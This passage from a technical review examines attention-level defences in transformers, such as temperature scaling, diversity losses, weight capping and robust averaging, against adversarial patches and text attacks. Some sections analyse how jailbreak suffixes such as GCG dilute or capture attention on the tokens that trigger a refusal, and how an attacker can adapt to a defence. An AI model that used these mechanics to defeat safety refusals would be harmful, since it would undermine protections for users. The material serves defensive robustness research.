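Entropy is also an awkward measure here, because the formula needs positive weights. Kobyzev and colleagues found that 41% of the weights that differential attention gives to the start marker are negative, so any entropy figure depends on how one converts these into shares. Anyone claiming that a defence sharpens attention should specify whether it lowers the entropy or raises the share of weight on the tokens that matter. For jailbreaks, the relevant measure is the share of weight on those tokens.

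### Why attention spreads out in longer inputs

Language models have a further reason to need sharper attention, because their inputs vary in length. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, prove that softmax attention must spread out as the number of tokens grows, as long as the logits stay within fixed limits. Suppose the largest and smallest logits in a row differ by at most δ. The most favoured token contributes at most exp(z_max/T) to the softmax, and each of the *n* tokens adds at least exp(z_min/T) to the denominator, so every weight satisfies

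$$\alpha_k\le\frac{1}{n}\,e^{\delta/T}$$

For fixed δ and T, this limit falls towards zero as *n* grows. A transformer with a finite vocabulary meets the condition because its layers can only produce vectors within a bounded region, however long the text is.

The limit matters in practice only for some heads. When Veličković and colleagues gave Gemma 2B about 4,000 tokens of program code, δ averaged 5.7 across its heads and reached 14.8 in one of them. At that length, a head with the average δ could give one token at most 7.4% of its attention. For the head with the largest δ, the limit would have no effect until the text reached 2.6 million tokens.

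Lowering the temperature delays the dilution of attention in long texts but doesn't prevent it. In the average head, no token can have more than 1% of the weight once the text exceeds about 30,000 tokens. At T = 0.4, the text would have to exceed about 150 million tokens before this limit applied.

A temperature of zero would avoid the problem by giving all the weight to the token with the largest logit, but Veličković and colleagues argue against this for models that are already trained. They trained a small network to find the largest of up to 16 items, and its attention was sharp on sets of that size but spread out on larger ones. They warn that the wrong item may have the largest logit in these larger sets, in which case a temperature of zero would give that item all the weight.

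They propose an adaptive temperature instead, which sharpens each row of attention weights at run time according to how spread out the row is. They present it as an ad hoc way to improve accuracy on larger inputs, not as a defence. The sharpening would also help an attacker who controls the strongest token in a spread-out row.

Unfamiliar inputs sometimes concentrate attention instead of spreading it out. In the regression experiments of *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning*, attention became more concentrated as the test data moved away from the training data. *Optimal Attention Temperature Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning under Distribution Shift* (2025) gives the rule of thumb that the best temperature is roughly proportional to the mean squared logit divided by the mean logit. This rule allows for both cases. If a shift in the data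 doubles every logit, the rule doubles the temperature, which cancels the change. The rule concerns accuracy on shifted data with no attacker.

### The case for flattening in language models

Maloyan's (2026) doctoral thesis, *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, gives the opposite advice for language models. It surveys changes to the attention step and recommends a temperature above 1 against GCG-type attacks. Maloyan argues that these attacks exploit the sensitivity of attention to small changes in queries, keys and values, and that flatter weights respond less. Hu, Chen and Ho lowered the temperature against the same attack. Their experiment is the more direct evidence, despite its gaps, because the thesis does not test a changed temperature.

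Maloyan lists two related methods. An entropy penalty raises the training loss when a row of attention weights has low entropy, which discourages the model from concentrating on a few tokens. Clipping the attention weights limits the influence of any single outlier. According to the thesis, such changes have increased robustness to a number of attacks in experiments, but nobody has proven that they improve the robustness measure the thesis uses.

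That measure starts from the worst change in the model's output distribution that a small edit to the prompt can cause, and averages it over prompts. Maloyan proves that robustness is high if the output has a small Lipschitz constant with respect to edit distance. An entropy penalty or a clip on the attention weights does not guarantee a small constant, because the edit can still affect the output through the value vectors. Even with a proof for small edits, we would know little about robustness to a jailbreak that adds 60 tokens.

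### Captured or diluted attention

Whether to raise or lower the temperature depends on how the attacker does damage. An adversarial patch on an image replaces one of a fixed number of tokens and may be designed to pull attention towards itself. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* shows an extreme case, in which an attack on the attention map of a ViT-B/16 concentrated nearly all the last layer's attention weight on one patch. An attacker who writes part of a prompt can instead add many tokens, each taking a little attention away from the request that should trigger a refusal.

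In a small example, a harmful request has 10 tokens, each with a logit of 2, and the attacker adds 60 tokens. In the first case, all 60 have a logit of 0. In the second, one of them has a logit of 3 instead.

| | T = 2 | T = 1 | T = 0.4 | T = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request's share, all added tokens weak | 31% | 55% | 96% | over 99.9% |
| Request's share, one added token strong | 30% | 48% | 44% | 6% |
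| Strong token's share | 5% | 13% | 54% | 94% |

Sharpening almost completely undoes the dilution in the first case. In the second case, mild sharpening helps slightly. The request's share of attention peaks at about 58% near T = 0.6, but at T = 0.2 the attacker's strong token has nearly all the weight. Raising the temperature to 2 cuts that token's share from 13% to 5%, but also reduces attention to the request.

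A temperature above 1, as in Smoothed Attention, therefore helps against an attack that draws attention to a token whose content is harmful. A temperature below 1 helps against an attack that dilutes attention to a token the model needs, provided that token still has a higher logit than any the attacker added. An attacker who knows the temperature is low can try to break that condition by adding one token with a high logit instead of many with low logits.

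## Diversifying attention and pooling neighbouring tokens

Changing the attention temperature makes each query's attention more or less concentrated, but does not change which token gets the most weight. If every query gives the most weight to the same token, a case of token overfocusing, they will still do so at any other temperature. Guo and colleagues designed two methods to reduce overfocusing. Token-aware Average Pooling (TAP) mixes each token with its neighbours before attention. The Attention Diversification Loss (ADL) is a training penalty that grows when different queries attend to the same tokens.

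### Pooling before attention

TAP sits in front of the attention step in every block. The idea is that a token with little information of its own may have useful neighbours, so mixing them in gives attention more tokens worth using. TAP works as follows:

1. Make K versions of every token. Version 0 is the token itself. Version *d*, for *d* from 1 to K − 1, is the average over a window of tokens spaced *d* apart. This spacing is the dilation.
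2. Predict K weights for each token, using two small convolutional layers that look at the token and its surroundings.
3. Add up the K versions with those weights and pass the result to attention.

$$\tilde x_i=\sum_{d=0}^{K-1}w_{i,d}\,\mathrm{pool}_d(x)_i$$

The weights differ from token to token, so the model can leave one token untouched and average another with its neighbours over a wide area. The predictor adds little computation because its first layer reduces each token from hundreds of numbers to K. The *Supplementary Materials for “Robustifying Token Attention for Vision Transformers”* (Guo, Stutz and Schiele, 2023) report that it adds about 2% to the computation of an attention layer and less than 1% to that of the whole model.

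Guo and colleagues compared TAP with simpler ways of mixing neighbours in FAN-B-Hybrid, the base-sized FAN model. The last column gives the mean corruption error, so lower is better.

| Step before attention | Parameters (millions) | Clean accuracy | ImageNet-C error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.4 | 83.9% | 46.1 |
| 3×3 average | 50.4 | 83.6% | 45.6 |
| 5×5 average | 50.4 | 82.7% | 45.5 |
| 3×3 convolution | 79.4 | 84.0% | 45.9 |
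| 5×5 convolution | 130.7 | 84.4% | 45.8 |
| TAP with larger windows instead of dilation | 50.7 | 84.1% | 45.5 |
| TAP | 50.7 | 84.3% | 44.9 |

Every method lowers the corruption error, but the plain 5×5 average also lowers clean accuracy by 1.2 points. Guo and colleagues attribute this loss to overlapping windows. Two side-by-side tokens share 20 of the 25 tokens in their 5×5 windows, so their averages are almost the same and fine detail disappears. A 3×3 window with a dilation of 2 spans the same area using nine tokens, and side-by-side tokens share none of them.

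Most of the recovery in clean accuracy comes from choosing the weights for each token. The version of TAP with larger windows also has overlapping windows, but its clean accuracy is 84.1%, 1.4 points above the 5×5 average. Dilation adds another 0.2 points and accounts for all of TAP's advantage over the 5×5 average on corrupted images.

The corruption error fell as the number of branches, K, rose from 1 (no pooling) to 4. More branches did not improve it significantly, so Guo and colleagues used K = 4. They also varied which layers had TAP. Using it only in the first 30% of layers, where overfocusing is mild, lowered the error by 0.4, and using it only in the remaining 70% lowered it by 1.1. They took this as a sign that TAP helps where overfocusing is severe. But there are more than twice as many layers in the deeper group, and the gain per layer is only slightly larger there.

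### Could pooling weaken an adversarial patch?

Replacing each token with a fixed average of its neighbourhood would make it much harder for one token to take most of the attention weight. In the earlier example, the attacked token has a logit 10 above the other 196 and gets 99% of the weight. If the model averages every image token over its 3×3 neighbourhood, and no normalisation follows, the nine tokens whose neighbourhoods include the attacked token each have a logit only 1.1 above the rest. Together they get 13% of the weight. A ninth of each of their values comes from the attacked token, so it supplies about 1.4% of the output.

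TAP does not guarantee this dilution because it computes its weights from tokens that the attacker alters. If the attacker makes the predictor put all the weight on version 0 of the patch token, the token stays undiluted and again receives nearly all the attention. A test of TAP against patches should therefore include the predictor in the attack.

### The loss and a worked example

ADL changes the training loss and leaves the architecture as it is. For each layer, the calculation takes the matrix of attention weights, with one row per query, and proceeds as follows:

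1. Set every weight below τ/N to zero, where N is the number of tokens.
2. Average the resulting rows to get a mean row.
3. Compute the cosine similarity between each row and the mean row, and average the results over the N rows.

Training then averages this quantity over all L layers, multiplies it by λ and adds it to the ordinary classification loss:

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{class}}+\frac{\lambda}{LN}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\cos\!\big(\hat A_i^{(l)},\,\bar A^{(l)}\big)$$

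Here Â is a row after thresholding and Ā is the mean row. Guo and colleagues used τ = 2 and λ = 1.

The threshold is there because many tiny weights can add up to a noticeable similarity between rows. If two queries among 196 tokens each put 10% of their weight on a different token and spread the rest evenly, the cosine similarity of their rows is still 0.36. With τ = 2, the threshold is about 1%, which removes the small weights and reduces the similarity to 0.

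Comparing each of 196 rows with their mean takes less computation than comparing all 19,110 pairs of rows. It also keeps the loss above 0 as long as any weights remain after thresholding, because each row is part of the mean. If each row keeps only one token and no two rows share a token, the loss is 1/√N, or about 0.07 for 196 tokens.

With N = 4 and τ = 2, the threshold is 0.5. In the rows where one token gets 0.7 of the attention, the other three get 0.1 each.

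| Attention weights | After thresholding | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| All four queries put 0.7 on token 1 | 0.7 on token 1 in every row | 1 |
| Two queries put 0.7 on token 1, two on token 2 | 0.7 on token 1 or token 2 | 0.71 |
| Each query puts 0.7 on itself | 0.7 on a different token in each row | 0.5 |
| Each query puts all its weight on itself | 1 on a different token in each row | 0.5 |
| All queries put 0.25 on every token | nothing | none |

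When each query puts 0.7 on itself, the mean row has 0.175 in all four places, so its length is 0.35. The cosine between each row and the mean row is therefore 0.7 × 0.175 / (0.7 × 0.35) = 0.5. For uniform rows the cosine is 0/0, which becomes 0 with the usual small constant in the denominator.

ADL therefore penalises queries for resembling one another, but not for concentrating their weight. Raising a query's weight on itself from 0.7 to 1 leaves the loss at 0.5. Flat attention avoids a penalty only because of the threshold. Without it, uniform rows would be identical and score 1, the same as complete overfocusing.

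Raising the temperature spreads each query's attention and makes the attention rows more alike, whereas ADL makes them less alike while letting each query stay focused. For example, if two of the four queries each put 0.7 on themselves, their full rows have a cosine similarity of 0.31. Raising T from 1 to 2 increases this to 0.73, because both rows move towards the same uniform distribution. The difference between the two methods matters because the spectral norm of the attention matrix is large when queries concentrate on the same token and small when they concentrate on different ones.

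The two properties also vary separately in trained models. Ponnock (2026), in *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?*, measured both in small vision transformers. Models trained to copy another model's attention had the most concentrated rows (average entropy 3.61) and the least similar ones (0.468 on the quantity that ADL penalises). Models trained from scratch had an average entropy of 4.34 and a similarity of 0.584.

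The loss is highest when overfocusing is complete, but it then provides no gradient for training to reduce it. If the same single token survives the threshold in every row, the cosine is 1 whatever that token's weight, and the weights below the threshold contribute no gradient. A threshold of 1% will usually leave several tokens in each row, which avoids the problem.

### Earlier diversity losses

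Researchers had already used diversity penalties in vision transformers, mainly to improve accuracy. Tokens in a deep transformer tend to become more alike from layer to layer. Overfocusing may contribute, because queries with identical attention weights receive identical attention outputs.

Gong, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Vision Transformers with Patch Diversification*, found an average cosine similarity above 0.7 between the patch vectors in the last layer of a 24-layer DeiT. They added three losses:

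- a penalty on the cosine similarity between patch vectors in the last layer;
- a contrastive loss that keeps each patch's last vector close to its own first-layer vector and away from those of other patches;
- a mixing loss, for which they combine patches from two images and train each output token to predict the class of the image it came from.

Together these losses raised the 24-layer DeiT-Base from 82.1% to 83.3% accuracy on ImageNet. Doubling the ordinary model's depth from 12 to 24 layers had not improved accuracy. The losses act on token vectors, so they affect the attention weights only indirectly. The mixing loss is closest to a patch defence, since a token has to ignore patches from the other image to predict its own class. But those patches come from ordinary photographs, whereas an adversarial patch is optimised to be hard to ignore.

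*The Principle of Diversity* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) penalises similarity among token vectors, among attention maps and among the model's weights. Its attention penalty compares heads with one another, whereas ADL compares queries. A model could keep this penalty low and still be overfocused, for example if all queries in one head attended to token 5 and all queries in another attended to token 80. Adding the attention penalty to the other losses in DeiT-small raised accuracy from 80.43% to 80.53%. Chen and colleagues argue that the attention penalty also limits the model's Lipschitz constant and so produces more robust representations, but they did not evaluate robustness. *Beyond Attentive Tokens* (Long, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) uses token diversity to decide which tokens a model can merge to save computation.

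### Results on natural corruption

Guo and colleagues' main experiments test robustness to natural corruption and shifts in the data, without an attacker. They trained each model on ImageNet for 300 epochs, using the original FAN and RVT recipes. Besides ImageNet-C, they used ImageNet-P, which measures how often predictions flip as an image changes slightly; ImageNet-A, a set of difficult natural photographs; and ImageNet-R, which has drawings, sculptures and other renditions of the classes. The table shows results for FAN-B-Hybrid. Lower is better for ImageNet-C and ImageNet-P.

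| Training | Clean accuracy | ImageNet-C error | ImageNet-P flip rate | ImageNet-A accuracy | ImageNet-R accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 83.9% | 46.1 | 31.3 | 39.6% | 52.7% |
| TAP | 84.3% | 44.9 | 30.3 | 41.0% | 53.9% |
| ADL | 84.0% | 44.4 | 29.8 | 41.4% | 54.2% |
| TAP and ADL | 84.3% | 43.7 | 29.2 | 42.3% | 54.6% |

The gain in clean accuracy comes from TAP. ADL barely changes clean accuracy but improves all four robustness measures more than TAP does, so a general improvement in accuracy cannot explain its effect. Separately, the two methods lower the ImageNet-C error by 1.2 and 1.7. Together they lower it by 2.4, less than the sum of 2.9, so their effects partly overlap.

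The improvement is uneven across the 15 corruptions. Pixelation and the three kinds of noise account for more than half of it. The error fell from 40.1 to 33.9 for Gaussian noise, but only from 51.6 to 51.3 for defocus blur, and it rose slightly for elastic distortion. Averaging neighbouring tokens would cancel some independent noise, but that can't be the whole reason, because ADL alone, which does no averaging, helps about as much with Gaussian noise as TAP does.

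Both methods together also helped three other architectures:

| Model | Clean accuracy | ImageNet-C error |
|---|---|---|
| DeiT-B | 82.0% → 82.4% | 48.5 → 46.6 |
| Swin-B | 83.4% → 84.0% | 54.4 → 51.9 |
| RVT-B | 82.6% → 83.1% | 46.8 → 44.7 |

Swin gained the most, whereas a raised temperature had barely helped it against adversarial patches.

Guo and colleagues fine-tuned FAN-B-Hybrid for segmentation on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes. TAP and ADL together raised the mIoU from 82.2 to 82.9 on clean scenes, from 67.3 to 69.7 on artificially corrupted ones, and from 60.6 to 63.6 on ACDC, a set of real scenes in bad conditions. On ACDC, the gain was largest on night scenes, from 45.9 to 51.0, and only 0.5 on foggy ones.

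The loss is sensitive to its settings. Increasing λ from 0.001 to 1 steadily lowered the corruption error, but λ = 10 made it much worse, perhaps because the penalty then interferes with learning to classify. The table gives the results for the threshold with ADL alone.

| τ | No ADL | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C error | 46.1 | 45.1 | 44.4 | 45.5 | 45.8 |

Raising τ from 2 to 3 loses about two-thirds of the benefit, even though the threshold for 196 tokens rises only from 1.0% to 1.5%. Guo and colleagues report one result per setting, so some of the difference may be chance variation between training runs. They also chose τ, λ and K on ImageNet-C, the benchmark for their main result. The gains on the other benchmarks and architectures make it less likely that the settings suit only ImageNet-C.

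In *Improving Robustness of Vision Transformers by Reducing Sensitivity to Patch Corruptions* (2023), Guo, Stutz and Schiele took a more direct approach by training the model to be less sensitive to corrupted patches. With this training, FAN-B-Hybrid had an ImageNet-C error of 44.5, almost the same as with the attention diversification loss (ADL) alone.

### What the loss does to attention

Under ADL, the attention matrix develops a strong diagonal, so each token attends mostly to itself. Adding TAP widens the diagonal to include nearby tokens. Guo and colleagues compare this to a skip connection, which also preserves a token's own information, and suggest that the diagonal makes attention stable under noise.

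Part of that stability is automatic, because a head in which every token attends only to itself has the same attention map for every image, noisy or clean. The map of such a head doesn't indicate how well the model copes with noise, since the noise still reaches the output through each token's value.

In the last layer of FAN-B-Hybrid, two of the eight heads became diagonal and the other six developed different patterns that reach across the image. The average cosine similarity between heads fell from 0.63 to 0.27, although the loss has no term that compares heads. This may be partly because the released code averages the heads before computing the loss, as Ponnock points out, whereas the published equations would also allow computing it in each head. With averaging, two diagonal heads can lower the loss for the whole layer even if some of the others remain overfocused. Computing ADL in each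 head separately would therefore be a better choice for limiting how much a patch can capture.

### An independent test of diversity

Ponnock tested whether making queries less alike improves robustness by itself. He trained ViT-S/16 models on ImageNet-100, a 100-class version of ImageNet. The models learned to classify while copying the attention maps of a teacher, which had learned by reconstructing hidden parts of images. Ponnock then added ADL, computed in each head, with λ set to 0.1, 0.3, 1 or 3, and trained three models per setting.

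At λ = 3, the similarity score fell from about 0.468 to 0.444, while attention entropy hardly changed. Ponnock compared models that were about equally accurate on ordinary images, and measured robustness by dividing accuracy on four shifted datasets, including ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R, by accuracy on ordinary images. For every value of λ, the average change was less than one percentage point, with no trend as λ rose.

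The experiment could have missed a modest benefit. With three models per setting, the 95% intervals extend 2.6 to 7.7 points either side of the average. The copying term also keeps attention close to the teacher's, so ADL could lower the similarity score by only about 5%. Guo and colleagues did not use this constraint and trained larger models on all of ImageNet.

Another of Ponnock's results weakens the case that diversity causes robustness. One model without ADL had stopped training early, with a robustness ratio of 0.437. When Ponnock reran it to the end of its schedule, the ratio rose to 0.490, but the similarity between rows stayed almost the same. So a model can become more robust without its queries becoming more diverse. The gains Guo and colleagues measured are real for their models, but they may come from another effect of the training penalty.

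### Attacked images

Training with ADL makes queries attend differently from one another on clean training images. The loss is not computed on the images an attacker later creates, so it does not constrain attention there, and the queries may still attend alike.

In the four-token example, changing one token can remove the diversity. Each query puts a weight of 0.7 on its own token, so its logit for that token is about 1.95 above its logits for the others. If an attacker changes token 1 so that every query's logit for it rises by 5, the other three queries each give it 94% of their weight, and the loss rises from 0.5 on the clean input to 1.

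A larger margin would have resisted this attack. If each query had put 99.9% on itself, the same increase would have given the attacked token only 5% of the other queries' weight. But ADL is 0.5 in both cases, so it doesn't encourage the larger margin. ADL also has little influence on the class token that DeiT classifies from. This token is one of 197 queries, so it can put all its weight on one patch with almost no effect on the loss.

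Guo and colleagues report only one adversarial test, in their supplement. They attacked FAN-B-Hybrid with bounded perturbations, using five steps of projected gradient descent.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 83.9% | 30.5% |
| TAP | 84.3% | 31.4% |
| ADL | 84.0% | 31.8% |
| TAP and ADL | 84.3% | 32.2% |

The improvement in adversarial robustness is small, although they describe it as great. Judging from the figures, the attack fools about 64% of correctly classified images on the ordinary model and 62% with both methods. They take the attack settings from the RVT experiments and give a step size of 0.5, but do not state the limit on how much each pixel can change, which makes the result hard to compare with others.

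A five-step attack is also too short to rule out gradient masking. ADL permits very sharp rows, which could weaken the attack by saturating the softmax. Jain and Dutta (2024) treat this as a real problem in vision transformers. To prevent gradient masking, they adjust the factors that scale the logits before the softmax, after adversarial training but before attacking the model. A two-point gain in accuracy under a short attack could easily disappear under a longer one, as most of the gains from JaSMin and SpecFormer did under AutoAttack.

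There appears to be no published test of TAP or ADL against adversarial patches or an adaptive attack, and Ponnock's study did not include one. Guo and colleagues released trained models with their code, so such a test would not require training from scratch. A designer who wants ADL to hold under attack could compute it on attacked images during adversarial training. The penalty would then apply to the inputs on which an attacker tries to make the queries agree.

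## Capping, robust averaging and randomisation

ADL acts only during training. Capping, robust averaging and randomisation act every time the model runs, so they also apply to attacked images.

### A ceiling on attention weights

Yuan and colleagues designed the Robust Attention Mechanism (RAM) as a defence for image segmentation. One part caps every attention weight at *c*, and the other deletes weights at random.

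To enforce the ceiling, RAM squeezes each logit *z* into a fixed range before the softmax:

$$z'=\frac12\left(\frac{z}{1+|z|}+1\right)\log\frac{(N-1)\,c}{1-c}$$

The fraction z/(1 + |z|) lies between −1 and 1, so the new logit lies between 0 and the logarithm. A token gets the largest weight when its logit is at the top of this range and all the others are at the bottom. With this logarithm, that weight is exactly *c*. Yuan and colleagues use c = 0.3, which gives a range from 0 to 4.43 for 197 tokens.

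In practice, the squeeze often keeps a token far below the ceiling. The table uses the earlier example, in which all other tokens have a logit of 0.

| | Ordinary attention | T = 4 | Ceiling of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One adversarial token, logit 10 | 99.1% | 5.9% | 3.7% |
| One legitimate token, logit 3 | 9.3% | 1.1% | 2.6% |
| 20 object tokens together, logit 3 | 69.4% | 19.3% | 37.3% |

The squeeze does better than a temperature of 4 in every row because it compresses large logits much more than small ones, whereas a temperature divides them all by the same number. With the squeeze, the adversarial token here would get at most 4.5% of the weight, however large its logit.

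However, the result depends on the values of the other logits. If they are all −10 instead of 0, the adversarial token gets 22%. The ceiling also applies to each token separately, so an attacker who controls 20 of the 197 tokens and can raise their logits without limit gets 51% of the weight.

The second part of RAM sets each attention weight to zero with probability 0.5. Ordinary dropout does this only during training, but RAM also does it at test time. RAM makes a separate random choice for each query-token pair, so about half the queries still attend to any given token of the patch. If the patch covers many tokens, nearly every query will still attend to some of them.

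In tests on SegFormer, a segmentation transformer, the ceiling provided almost all the protection. In the false-label attack, the attacker's score was 49.3 without a defence, 46.8 with dropout alone, 34.1 with the ceiling alone and 33.7 with both. The clean score stayed between 48.1 and 48.4 throughout.

### RAM against patches

Yuan and colleagues tested RAM with the same five segmentation models and 150×150-pixel patches that were used for Smoothed Attention. Each cell shows the mIoU without RAM, then with it. As before, the mIoU in the attack columns is between the model's map and the attacker's, so lower is better.

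| Segmentation method / backbone | Clean mIoU | Attack: false labels | Attack: stripes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonlocal / ResNet-50 | 42.1 → 42.0 | 40.4 → 14.6 | 28.7 → 7.1 |
| Segmenter / ViT | 49.7 → 49.1 | 70.4 → 53.8 | 60.5 → 45.8 |
| UPerNet / DeiT | 45.4 → 44.7 | 79.2 → 51.7 | 85.1 → 48.3 |
| SeMask / Swin | 49.4 → 48.6 | 30.6 → 18.3 | 26.1 → 14.9 |
| UPerNet / Swin | 47.6 → 46.8 | 22.8 → 14.3 | 17.2 → 9.9 |

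RAM lowers the attacker's score more than a raised temperature does in every row, and it reduces clean mIoU by less than one point. The difference is largest for DeiT, where raising the temperature lowered the attacker's score very little.

With RAM, the attacker gets less of the intended map, but the models with global attention still mislabel most of the picture. On SegFormer, the false-label attack cut the share of correctly labelled pixels from 82.1% to 7.6%, and RAM raised it only to 13.9%. For UPerNet with Swin under the same attack, RAM raised the share from 41.6% to 49.5%.

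The benefit also shrinks as the patch grows. On SegFormer, RAM reduced the attacker's score by 57% for a patch 100 pixels wide, 41% for 125 pixels, 32% for 150 and 23% for 175. This fits the arithmetic above, since a larger patch covers more tokens, each with its own allowance.

Yuan and colleagues gave the attacker white-box access and ran ten attacks of 400 steps each. These included Lovisotto and colleagues' attack on the attention logits, AutoAttack, and two attacks built against RAM, one that rewards high variance in the attention weights and one that rewards attention to the patch. RAM lowered the attacker's score under all ten.

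The two purpose-built attacks are poor evidence, though. On DeiT with RAM they scored 37.1 and 39.1 with false labels, while the standard attack they extend scored 51.7 and AutoAttack scored 60.4. Setting the extra term's weight to zero would turn either back into the standard attack, so a well-tuned version should do at least as well as that attack.

It is unclear whether any attack averaged over the random dropout. One attack averages its loss over random transformations, but Yuan and colleagues give examples such as rotation and added noise, and don't state the number of draws. That attack scored 49.4 on DeiT, again below the standard attack. The ceiling on logits could also cause some gradient masking. At a logit of 10, the slope of the squeezing function is 1/121 of its slope at 0, so an attacker who has already raised a logit gets little gradient for raising it further.

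The extra computation is a few simple operations per logit. Yuan and colleagues give no running times.

### Why one token can move a mean but not a median

A cap limits an attacked token's attention weight but not its value vector, so a token with a small weight can still change the output greatly. Robust averaging addresses this by changing how attention combines the value vectors.

The ordinary attention output is the point *o* that minimises the weighted sum of squared distances to the values:

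$$o=\arg\min_{o}\ \sum_j \alpha_j\,\|v_j-o\|^2$$

Because the distances are squared, values further away pull harder on the solution. With unsquared distances, each value pulls with a force equal to its weight, however far away it is, and the solution is a weighted median. For example, if five tokens have equal weights and the values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the mean and the median are both 3. If an attacker changes the 5 to 500, the mean rises to 102 but the median stays at 3.

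The median stops protecting the output once the attacker holds more than half of the attention weight, because the median then equals the attacker's value. If a patch captures 99% of a query's attention, it moves an ordinary output 99% of the way to its own value and moves a median all the way there. Robust averaging therefore helps against extreme values with modest weights, but it needs a cap or a similar measure to handle captured attention.

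Mu and Wagner brought the idea to vision transformers in 2021 with Robust Self-Attention, which detects outlying tokens and masks them before averaging. Hou, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *ProTransformer*, developed a version that fits into an already trained transformer without further training. It replaces the averaging in each attention layer with these steps:

1. Compute the ordinary attention output.
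2. Measure the distance *d* from each token's value to that output.
3. Multiply each attention weight by a factor that depends on *d*, and rescale the weights to sum to 1.
4. Compute the weighted mean again and return to step 2, usually for three rounds.

The factor depends on the penalty that replaces the squared distance:

| Penalty | Factor at distance *d* | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Squared distance | constant | ordinary attention |
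| Plain distance (ℓ₁) | 1/d | weighted median |
| Huber | min(1, δ/d) | ordinary mean for values within δ, closer to a median beyond it |
| Minimax concave penalty (MCP) | max(1/d − 1/γ, 0) | ignores values further away than γ |

Hou and colleagues prove that no round can increase the total penalty. With MCP, the procedure can still settle on the wrong answer because it starts from the ordinary output. Suppose all the clean tokens have the value 0, the attacker's token has the value 10, and γ is 4. If the attacker's token has 20% of the weight, the output starts at 2. The attacker's value is 8 away, which is more than γ, so its factor is 0 and the output returns to 0 in the next round. If the attacker's token has 99% of the weight, the output starts at 9.9. The clean tokens are then more than γ away, so their factors are 0 and the output moves to 10.

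### ProTransformer on text and images

Most of the tests use small language models and attacks that replace words with synonyms or add typing errors. Hou and colleagues used the MCP version on AG News, a set of news articles on four topics. The table shows accuracy without the defence, then with it.

| Model | Clean | TextFooler | TextBugger | DeepWordBug | PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 94.2% → 93.2% | 19.7% → 39.2% | 31.7% → 48.3% | 37.5% → 51.8% | 43.1% → 56.2% |
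| ALBERT | 93.0% → 93.8% | 20.6% → 48.9% | 26.1% → 41.8% | 38.9% → 59.5% | 35.9% → 63.1% |
| DistilBERT | 93.5% → 93.9% | 13.2% → 29.3% | 33.6% → 48.7% | 30.0% → 34.3% | 36.5% → 50.5% |
| RoBERTa | 93.4% → 93.7% | 13.0% → 24.4% | 32.5% → 34.3% | 41.2% → 45.5% | 34.0% → 39.4% |

The gains range from 2 to 28 points, with almost no loss of clean accuracy. The attacks search for harmful edits by querying the model, and TextFooler uses about 380 queries per text on the defended BERT. They don't use gradients, so gradient masking can't explain the gains, but they also aren't designed to exploit the new averaging. The defence contains no randomness, so an attacker would gain nothing by averaging the model's outputs over repeated runs.

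Some of the published figures combine results from different settings. On a task that asks whether one sentence follows from another, the summary for DistilBERT gives 63.3% clean accuracy and 28.2% under TextFooler, compared with 62.5% and 7.9% for the plain model. In the detailed results, the 63.3% comes from γ = 0.2, where accuracy under attack was only 9.4%, and the 28.2% comes from γ = 0.4, where clean accuracy was only 56.0%. Using γ = 0.3 gave 62.4% and 20.6%, which is still a clear improvement. The summary for BERT on AG News also mixes settings, but this changes its figures by less than two points.

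The method works less well on larger models. On LLaMA, a language model with 7 billion parameters, the ℓ₁ and MCP versions reduce accuracy too much, and Hou and colleagues recommend the Huber version or a combination of Huber and MCP. The ℓ₁ and MCP versions probably reduce accuracy because they alter the average even when all the values are close together, while Huber does not.

The most striking result is for Vicuna, another 7-billion-parameter model, where GCG jailbreak suffixes succeeded on 91.8% of harmful requests without a defence and on 1.8% with the Huber version at δ = 0.1. But the attacker optimised these suffixes on the undefended Vicuna, so the result doesn't show how well the defence works against an attacker who knows about it. Hou and colleagues also attacked the defended model directly, and the average improvement they claim for Vicuna in their abstract is only 10.4%.

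Such a low δ may also damage the model. If most values lie more than 0.1 from the output, the Huber version behaves almost like ℓ₁, which lowered LLaMA's accuracy too much. A model that can no longer write sensible answers would also have a low attack success rate. At δ = 1, where the averaging is closer to normal, the jailbreaks succeeded 70.0% of the time.

In their image experiments, Hou and colleagues used bounded perturbations instead of adversarial patches. The table shows the accuracy of a vision transformer on CIFAR-10 under projected gradient descent.

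| | Clean | 1 level | 4 levels | 8 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 98.7% | 34.6% | 1.8% | 0.3% |
| ViT with robust averaging | 98.4% | 77.4% | 48.1% | 33.4% |

An accuracy of 33.4% at 8 levels would be remarkable for a model without adversarial training. Bounded perturbations don't create a single outlier for robust averaging to discard, but Hou and colleagues find that attacks push values further from the attention output, which the method could correct. Gradient masking is an equally plausible explanation for the accuracy. Once a value is further than γ from the output, its factor is zero and stays zero after a small change, so the attack gets no gradient for bringing the value back within range. The image tests used only a single-step attack and projected gradient descent. AutoAttack, which includes a search without gradients, would help distinguish the two explanations.

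Robust averaging takes more computation than capping because each round measures the distance between every output and every value. With three rounds, the attention step takes about 3.5 times as many operations. The average running time for BERT on AG News rose from 6.1 to 14.3 milliseconds.

### Adding random tokens

Randomised defences leave the attacker uncertain about what the model will compute. Gong, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Random Entangled Tokens for Adversarially Robust Vision Transformer*, add one random token *r* to the input of each attention head. Unlike an ordinary token, it doesn't compete for attention weight. The softmax covers only the original tokens, and the random token's contribution is added afterwards:

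$$o_i=\sum_j\alpha_{ij}v_j+(q_i\cdot k_r)\,v_r$$

Every token's output therefore shifts along the same random direction v_r, by an amount that depends on its query. The weights among the image tokens do not change, so the method does not stop a patch from capturing them. It is meant to make the gradients an attacker computes in one run less useful in the next.

During adversarial training, the model receives ordinary random tokens, which get it used to the noise. At test time, each head prepares a pair of tokens:

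1. Draw the first token from a normal distribution.
2. Adjust a second token, using gradients, so that its contribution responds to input changes as differently as possible from that of the first.
3. Rescale the second token to the same mean and standard deviation as the first.
4. Choose one of the two at random and use it in the attention step.

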